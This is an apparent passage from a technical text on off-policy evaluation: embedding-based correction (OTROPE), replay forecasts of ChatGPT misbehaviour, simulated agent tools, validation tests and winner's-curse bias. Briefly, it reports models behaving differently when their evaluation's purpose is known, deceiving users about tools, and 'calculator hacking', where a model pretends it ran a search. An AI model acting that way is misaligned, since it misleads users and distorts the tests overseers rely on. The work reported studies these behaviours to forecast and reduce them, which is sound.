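Sometimes the evaluator has plenty of grades for an old model and none for the new one. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, propose a correction for this case that needs no token probabilities. They convert each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then choose weights v_i for the graded old responses so that the weighted collection lies as close as possible to the new responses:

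estimate = (1/N) Σ_j g(new response j) + Σ_i v_i (y_i − g(old response i))

g is the judge's prediction and N is the number of new responses. The formula has the form of a doubly robust estimate, with these weights in place of importance weights. The exact solution matches each new response to the nearest graded one, and v_i is the share of new responses matched to graded response i. Xiang and colleagues use a smoothed version that is easier to compute.

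The method works if texts with similar meanings lead to similar errors by the judge. The old responses must also cover the same range of meanings as the new ones, which is easier to satisfy than overlap in exact wording. The weights always add up to 1, so the mean weight can't reveal a failure of coverage. An evaluator could instead check how far each new response is from the nearest graded one. If many are far away, the correction is an extrapolation.

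Xiang and colleagues tested the method on human preferences, using a combination of five small models as the judge. A policy's value was the share of comparisons it won against a pool of other models. On Chatbot Arena, they used 1,600 graded comparisons involving an early chatbot, Koala-13B, to estimate the win rates of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. On RewardBench 2, they used grades for Llama and Qwen models to evaluate Claude 3.5 Sonnet, alone and mixed with human writers. The last four columns give the average absolute error.

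| Target | True win rate | Weights alone | Doubly robust | Unweighted correction | OTROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.755 | 0.414 | 0.088 | 0.086 | 0.049 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.607 | 0.272 | 0.065 | 0.075 | 0.010 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.843 | 0.273 | 0.125 | 0.139 | 0.103 |
| Claude and humans | 0.870 | 0.263 | 0.129 | 0.105 | 0.071 |

OTROPE had the lowest error in every row. The weights in the third and fourth columns came from a classifier trained to tell the two sets of responses apart, so the comparison does not show how true probability ratios would have performed. The ranking depended somewhat on the embedding. When the researchers replaced it with simple word counts, the doubly robust estimate tied with OTROPE in one of four Arena tests and beat it in another.

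Having people grade 100 of the new model's responses would often be better still. The average error would be about 0.03 to 0.04, which is lower than OTROPE's in every row except GPT-3.5 Turbo. OTROPE is therefore most useful when new grades are unavailable or very expensive.

### Fresh replies to old conversations

An evaluator can cut off a logged conversation after a user's message and have the new model generate the next reply. The conversation up to that point, called the prefix, still reflects the old model's behaviour and the user's reactions to it. This method assumes that both models reach each prefix equally often.

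In the earlier help-desk example, asking for details before answering raised the success rate from 65% to 77.5%. If the old assistant never asked, new answers to its logged requests would succeed only 65% of the time, so the evaluator would miss the benefit of asking.

Real prefixes are appealing because test prompts can differ even more from real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured, correctly or incorrectly, changed its success rate substantially.

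In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used prefixes of ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often new models would misbehave. They drew on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. A candidate model wrote the next reply to each prefix, and an automatic grader checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about tools. After the release, they applied the same grader to real traffic and compared the rates.

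### How well the forecasts held after release

For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction of the change right 84% of the time. A standard safety test, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, covered 13 of these cases. The test got the direction right in 7 of them, and replaying conversations got it right in 12. Three of the test's six misses were ties in which neither model had any failures.

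In the one case that replay got wrong, Williams and colleagues predicted that disallowed sexual content would fall from 56 to 38 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but in real traffic it rose from 53 to 89.

The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed the final forecasts after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. They had expected to beat a simple rule that assumes each rate stays the same as for the previous model, but overall they did not. Replay was closer than the rule in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. An evaluator doesn't know beforehand which categories will change a lot, so replay's better record on those categories is hard to use.

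The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 reply to prefixes from its own conversations. Any difference between these replies and real traffic had to come from the replay setup, such as tools that responded differently. Comparing these replies with GPT-5.4's replies to the old model's prefixes then isolated the effect of the prefixes. The replay setup caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5.

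In these releases, old prefixes distorted the estimates less than inaccurate tools did. But each model differed only modestly from the last, and Williams and colleagues caution that the results may not hold for a model with very different abilities. Replay is also likely to miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

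Outside researchers can't use private conversations, so the team also tried making forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those from recent ChatGPT data, and they were right about which of two models would do better 64% of the time.

### Agents that use tools

Fresh samples can be expensive for agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, cite a cost of up to $2,829 for one evaluation on GAIA, a test for assistants. They run each model on a random part of a test and predict its other scores from patterns across models and questions. Because they choose the questions at random, they know the exact sampling probabilities and can use them to correct the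 predictions' bias. If predicted and true scores have a correlation of 0.7, using the predictions cuts the estimate's variance by about half. In their experiments, the method found the best model with up to 46% fewer runs than a standard approach without predictions.

An untested agent running on live systems might also delete files or leak data, so Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the agent's tools. They used about 120,000 logged runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by the company's staff. The imitating model had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services.

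With all of this help, another model asked to pick the real run chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without it, the model chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time. GPT-5.4's simulated rates of misbehaviour were also similar to its real ones, which realistic-looking runs don't guarantee. The alignment tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) include a forecast from replayed Codex traffic.

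The bank Nubank uses simulated conversations to screen customer-service agents before live tests. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that a batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes and that the simulations have exposed failed tool calls. In these simulations, the tools return invented data in the correct format. The bank still decides whether to deploy an agent based on results with real customers.

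A more ambitious approach is to learn a simulator of the whole environment from logs. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train a simulator that represents each observation, such as a web page, as a list of numbers. It generates the next observation by gradually refining random noise, based on the history and the agent's latest action. The agent then responds to that observation with another action, and a separate part of the simulator predicts the reward.

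The tests used four benchmarks: answering questions by searching, science tasks, household tasks described in text, and shopping on a simulated website. Five of the six settings each used five versions of one agent, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions replaced by random ones. The sixth combined versions of two agents. The tests measured the correlation between the estimated ranking and the ranking from real runs.

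| Method | Mean rank correlation | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion simulator | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Self-normalised weights | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Plain weights | −0.61 | −0.90 |

The weights were unlikely to work because the log ratio for a whole run reached 35 nats, a factor of about 10¹⁵. Liu, Xiong and colleagues attribute the positive result for self-normalised weights to ties that arose when numbers became too small for the computer to represent.

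The simulator's result is weaker evidence than it looks. Five of the six correlations were computed from only five points each, and the 95% interval for one runs from −0.91 to 1. The task was also easy, because an evaluator could probably have ranked the versions by assuming that random actions make an agent worse.

Another problem is that the simulator steers each observation towards ones that make the agent's later actions more probable. A website responds to a given click in the same way whichever agent made it, so the steering changes a part of the process that should stay fixed. Steering did help with ranking. In a test with one random seed, removing it lowered the correlation on the shopping task from 0.90 to 0.30. As with the robot simulators, the estimated success rates could still be wrong even when the correlation is high.

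## Testing an estimate before relying on it

An evaluator can test the method that produced an estimate on policies whose values they know. They can't check the estimate itself against the target policy's true value because that policy has never run.

### Policies that have already run

The easiest test is to estimate the value of the logging policy itself, which is already known from the log as the average outcome (0.78 on the help desk). The evaluator recalculates the probabilities from the policy's code and divides them by the recorded ones. Every weight should be 1, so the reweighted estimate should equal that average. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the log. The language-model probabilities in the Chatbot Arena experiment failed a test of this kind.

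Checking that a conditional model reproduces the average outcome in the old data is a weak test, because any least-squares regression with a constant does this for the records it was fitted to. Testing on held-out records is better, but most of those records still show the actions that the logging policy favoured.

Predicting the result of a different past policy is harder. The evaluator estimates that policy's value from the first policy's log, then compares the estimate with the result the policy achieved. The two policies should have run at the same time on randomly divided requests, so that a change in the requests can't explain a difference between the estimate and the result. The table shows how the regression with a common effect of answering, fitted to a large log from the original policy, would do on several policies.

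| Policy | True value | Regression's estimate | Effective share of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 0.78 | 0.78 | 100% |
| Answers 90% of routine and 20% of hard requests | 0.765 | 0.775 | 95% |
| Tosses a coin for every request | 0.70 | 0.78 | 36% |
| Always answers (target) | 0.65 | 0.73 | 18% |

The second policy is so close to the first that the regression's error is only 0.01. This is smaller than the standard error of that policy's measured success rate, which is 0.013 with 1,000 requests, so the regression would appear to work. Testing on the coin-tossing policy reveals an error of 0.08. That test would also reveal a missing difficulty label, because a model without the label also predicts 0.78 for that policy.

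A past policy is a good test of an estimation method only if it differed from the logging policy about as much as the target policy does, and relied on the same rare actions. The effective sample size measures how much a policy differs from the logging policy, but not which actions account for the difference. For example, a policy that escalates every routine request differs a lot from the logging policy, but you can't use its results to check estimates for a policy that answers hard requests.

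If no suitable past policy exists, an evaluator who suspects confounding can still try to prove a model wrong. Taufiq does this for simulators of patients, using bounds that hold whatever the hidden causes are. Without the difficulty label, the help-desk log shows 425 successes among 500 answered requests. Answering the other 500 could have added anywhere from 0 to 500 successes, so the value of always answering lies between 0.425 and 0.925, ignoring sampling error. These bounds rule out a model that predicts 0.95, but not one that predicts 0.85, which is also incorrect.

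### Logs made from labelled data

Researchers often create logs for which they know the value of every policy. They take a labeled data set, such as images of handwritten digits, and train a classifier on part of it to serve as the target policy. For each remaining record, a simulated logging policy picks a label, and the log records only whether that label was right. Each method estimates the classifier's accuracy from this log, and researchers compare the estimate with the true accuracy, which they calculate from the full set of labels. They repeat the simulation hundreds of times to measure each method's bias and variance separately.

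A simulation lets an evaluator test policies that differ by any amount from the one that produced the logs. The evaluator can make it resemble their own problem by matching the number of records, number of actions and spread of weights. But the simulated context is complete and the probabilities are exact, so the test can't reveal confounding or faulty records in the real log. Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020), in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, also object that such simulations are not guaranteed to resemble real systems.

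### A small live trial

A live trial doesn't require complete context, recorded probabilities or overlap, so it can catch errors that every other test misses. On the help desk, answering 100 randomly chosen requests would estimate the success rate of always answering with a standard error of 0.048, about as precisely as reweighting 1,000 logged requests. It would also produce about 50 answers to hard requests, whereas a log of 1,000 requests from the 1% logging policy contains about five. Detecting small differences requires much larger trials, with roughly 14,000 requests under each policy for a change of one percentage point.

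A short trial can still miss slow effects. More traffic makes its estimates more precise but doesn't shorten the wait for later outcomes. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) describes an online marketplace that chose among five push notifications. The marketplace wanted conversions (purchases or similar results) weeks later, but trained its system on a same-day signal. Users with a stronger signal were more likely to convert, yet the notifications with the strongest average signal tended to have the worst conversion rates (a rank correlation of about −0.8, though from only five notifications). An accurate estimate of the same-day signal would therefore have favoured the wrong notifications.

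### Results on classification data

Zhu used nine classification data sets to estimate a classifier's error rate, with 500 simulated logs in each of 20 repetitions. The model was linear. In a second experiment, Zhu multiplied each logging probability by a random factor with a mean of 1, to imitate errors in the recorded probabilities. The table gives root mean squared errors for three of the data sets.

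| Data set and probabilities | Model alone | Reweighting | Doubly robust | Zhu's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, exact | 0.507 | 0.070 | 0.075 | 0.036 |
| Letter, disturbed | 0.505 | 0.319 | 0.337 | 0.034 |
| Yeast, exact | 0.215 | 0.139 | 0.140 | 0.098 |
| Yeast, disturbed | 0.218 | 0.230 | 0.470 | 0.089 |
| Glass, exact | 0.218 | 0.233 | 0.238 | 0.238 |
| Glass, disturbed | 0.215 | 0.302 | 0.282 | 0.226 |

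With exact probabilities, the model alone had the largest error on seven of the nine data sets. The exceptions were the two smallest, with 214 and 336 records. With disturbed probabilities, the model alone beat both reweighting and the doubly robust estimate on three data sets.

Zhu's method multiplies each logged outcome by the target policy's probability of the action, then fits a smooth curve that predicts this product from the logging probability. To get the estimate, it adds up the curve's predictions for all actions in each context and averages these sums over contexts. The method had a lower error than reweighting on eight of the nine data sets when the probabilities were exact, and on all nine when they were disturbed.

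The experiment probably overstates how well the method would work in practice. The simulated logging policy drew its probabilities at random, so they carried no information about which label was right, and the method lost little by nearly ignoring them. Real logging policies usually give higher probabilities to actions that work. In a separate simulation by Zhu where better actions had higher logging probabilities, the method's error was 0.040, compared with 0.045 for reweighting.

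Researchers still use such tests. *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) converts four classification data sets in this way to study logs from two policies at once.

### The fashion retailer's logs

Saito and colleagues released real logs from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion retailer. For seven days in November 2019, the site chose at random between two policies each time it recommended items. One policy picked items uniformly at random. The other, Bernoulli Thompson sampling, favoured items that seemed likely to get clicks. The data cover three campaigns (all items, men's and women's) and contain about 26 million records, each with the probability that the policy would pick the item shown.

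The researchers used the second policy's logs to estimate the click rate of random recommendations, then compared the estimate with the actual rate in the random policy's own logs. They repeated this on 200 resampled logs of each size. The table gives root mean squared errors in clicks per 1,000 recommendations. The true rates were about 3.5 clicks per 1,000 for all items and 5.1 for men's items.

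| Method | All items, 10,000 records | All items, 300,000 | Men's, 10,000 | Men's, 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reweighting | 1.90 | 0.49 | 3.68 | 0.79 |
| Self-normalised | 1.64 | 0.51 | 3.66 | 0.64 |
| Model alone | 0.80 | 1.03 | 3.04 | 0.77 |
| Doubly robust | 1.20 | 0.48 | 3.75 | 0.61 |
| Doubly robust, shrunken weights | 0.77 | 0.32 | 3.73 | 0.46 |

With 300,000 records, shrinking the weights in the doubly robust correction gave the lowest error in all three campaigns. With 10,000, the model alone was best for men's and women's items, but its error for men's items was 60% of the true click rate. More data improved the other methods far more than the model, whose error rose in the all-items campaign. The data include only two policies, so they can't show how accurate these methods would be if the new policy differed more from the old one.

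Lee and colleagues found that the model's intervals were also misleading. They used a public sample of about 10,000 of ZOZOTOWN's random recommendations to estimate the other policy's click rate, which was 0.420%. The model's 95% interval, from 0.438% to 0.474%, missed the true rate. The reweighted interval contained it but was about 0.8 percentage points wide, almost twice the rate, so it was little use for a decision. On a data set of forest types, the model's interval for a classifier's accuracy was 0.679 to 0.688, but the true accuracy was 0.729. The intervals from reweighting and the doubly robust method were wider and contained the true accuracy.

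The methods that did best with plenty of data all used the weights but limited the effect of large ones. They were the shrunken estimate at ZOZOTOWN, SWITCH-DR in the classification tests by Wang and colleagues, and self-normalisation in a simulation with ten actions that *Counterfactual Evaluation for Recommendation Systems* describes. All of these tests used exact or recorded probabilities. The model alone was most competitive when there were few records. In Zhu's experiment, errors in the probabilities narrowed its disadvantage, but it still did worse than reweighting on six of the nine data sets.

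### Letting the data choose the method

Since the best method depends on the problem, an evaluator might want to use the data to choose it. In *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*, Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2024) split the log at random, then estimate the new policy's results with a candidate method on one part and an unbiased method, such as reweighting, on the other. They average the squared difference between the two estimates over ten splits, add a margin for how much the squared difference varies, and choose the candidate with the lowest total.

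On nine classification data sets, this selection method avoided the worst of three candidates and was more accurate on average than two earlier methods. In 90 further conditions, it often matched the settings that theory recommends for particular estimators. It also works for estimators that have no such recommendations.

However, every split reuses the same log, so the procedure favors estimators that agree with that log's reweighted estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. Suppose a log of 100 requests from the 1% logging policy happens to contain no answered hard requests. In every split, reweighting then gives about 0.45 for always answering. A model using the correct rates from earlier tests would estimate 0.65 and score worse than plain reweighting. Cief and colleagues also found that a biased validator favors candidates with a similar bias.

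Another approach is to choose the method that best predicts a past policy's results. Cief and colleagues object that this method may not suit the target policy. Felicioni, Benigni and Ferrari Dacrema (2024), in *Automated Off-Policy Estimator Selection via Supervised Learning*, instead trained a program on 250,000 simulated evaluation problems to predict each method's error from features of the problem. On ZOZOTOWN's logs, the method the program chose had a mean squared error 79% above that of the best available method, compared with 454% for an earlier selection procedure. The program also did better in 37 of 40 tests on classification data. Felicioni and colleagues caution that it may fail on real problems that differ from the simulated ones.

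Choosing the settings within a method carries the same risk. In one ZOZOTOWN test, the automatic rule for shrinking the weights gave an error of 0.32 clicks per 1,000, while the best setting would have given 0.25 and the worst one tried gave 0.96.

### Keeping the best of many policies

An unbiased method becomes biased if the evaluator scores many policies and keeps the one with the highest estimate. Suppose the 1% logging policy answered five hard requests in a log of 1,000, one on each weekday, and only Monday's and Tuesday's answers succeeded. A search program might select a policy that answers every routine request, answers hard ones on Mondays and Tuesdays, and escalates the rest. Each of the two successes has a weight of 100, so the reweighted estimate is 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.21 = 0.86. If the weekday makes no difference, the policy's true value is 0.74, which is worse than the logging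 policy (0.79) and escalating every hard request (0.80).

Saito and Nomura (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*, prove that this bias is general for unbiased estimates:

expected estimate of the winner ≥ true value of the best candidate ≥ expected true value of the winner

When the candidate with the highest estimate is chosen, its estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value. This is because the winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best candidate, which is right on average, and no candidate's true value is higher than that of the best one. In simulations, a program tried 1,000 settings for training a policy and scored each resulting policy by reweighting the same 1,000 records. The estimated value kept rising, while the true value hardly improved or fell. When the logging policy was already good,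 the chosen policy was worse than it. An adaptive search led to larger overestimates than a random search because it kept trying settings near those with high estimates.

When a model scores the policies, the search favours those whose results the model overestimates. Lee and colleagues simulated data in which the best choice was to send everyone the same message. A policy that picked the message with the highest predicted outcome for each user seemed to offer an improvement of up to 32% with 20 messages. No improvement was possible, and a doubly robust estimate showed none.

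Fitting a second model to separate data does not solve this if both models are wrong in the same way. With the 1% logging policy, the regression with a common effect ranks answering every request highest and predicts a value of 0.83. A second regression fitted to new logs would also predict 0.83 on average, although the true value is 0.65.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that model-based evaluation can find gains that don't exist, even with accurate models, random assignment and separate data for choosing and evaluating a policy. Models that can represent the truth can also produce false gains, because regularisation pulls their predictions towards a default where data are scarce. The researchers simulated the placement of refugees in cities so that no policy could raise employment above the level of random assignment.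 Model-based evaluation still estimated gains of around 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% in published studies. The researchers found 55 papers on data-driven decisions in the journal *Management Science*, and 53 of them relied on such evaluations.

The simulation does not show that the real placement programmes fail. Bastani and colleagues note that one of the teams they criticised has since established gains using estimates that do not depend on an outcome model.

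It is safer to choose the policy using one part of the log and evaluate it on another, by reweighting or with a doubly robust estimate. Across new logs, the estimate for the weekday policy would average 0.74. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) follows this procedure and also searches for policies whose improvement is likely to be statistically significant in the held-out data. The bias returns if the evaluator scores many policies on the held-out part and again keeps the best.

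### What to report

Readers need enough detail to judge the estimate for themselves. For the policy of always answering, evaluated on 1,000 requests from the original logging policy, a report could state:

| Item | Help-desk example |
|---|---|
| Policies | Old: answers 90% of routine and 10% of hard requests. New: answers all |
| Outcome | Whether the request succeeded |
| Candidate policies scored | Two, both proposed before the evaluation |
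| Source of the propensities | Recorded by the assistant at each decision |
| Overlap | Half of the new policy's actions had a logging probability of 10%, and none had zero; the mean weight is 1.0 |
| Effective sample size | 180, by the usual formula |
| Model error where the new policy acts | Predicted success on answered hard requests 58%, observed 40% |
| Reweighted estimate | 0.65, with a 95% interval of 0.56 to 0.74 |
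| Conditional-model estimate | 0.73, with a 95% interval of 0.67 to 0.79 |
| Doubly robust estimate | 0.65, with a 95% interval of 0.58 to 0.72 |

The model here is the regression with a common effect. Its interval is the narrowest but excludes the true value.

When the estimates disagree, the evaluator should first check whether chance could explain the gap. Here the model's estimate exceeds the doubly robust one by 0.08, about twice the standard error of the gap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The model is the most likely source of the error, because the weights are moderate and the assistant recorded its probabilities. The model's error on hard requests confirms this. With the 1% logging policy, the gap would be only about 1.3 times its standard error, so the evaluator could not tell which estimate was wrong and should report a range that covers both.

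Sometimes both estimates are wrong. If the assistant never answered hard requests, reweighting gives 0.45 for a policy of always answering, and a model that extrapolates from routine requests gives 0.85. The mean weight of 0.5, instead of the expected 1, is a sign that neither figure is reliable. If the mean weight differs from 1 because the recorded probabilities are wrong, the evaluator should correct them before comparing the estimates again.

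Agreement between the two methods is reassuring only if they don't share a flaw. For example, when the difficulty label is missing and the propensities are estimated, both give the same wrong figure of 0.85. Logs from the coin-tossing policy or a small live trial would reveal the error.
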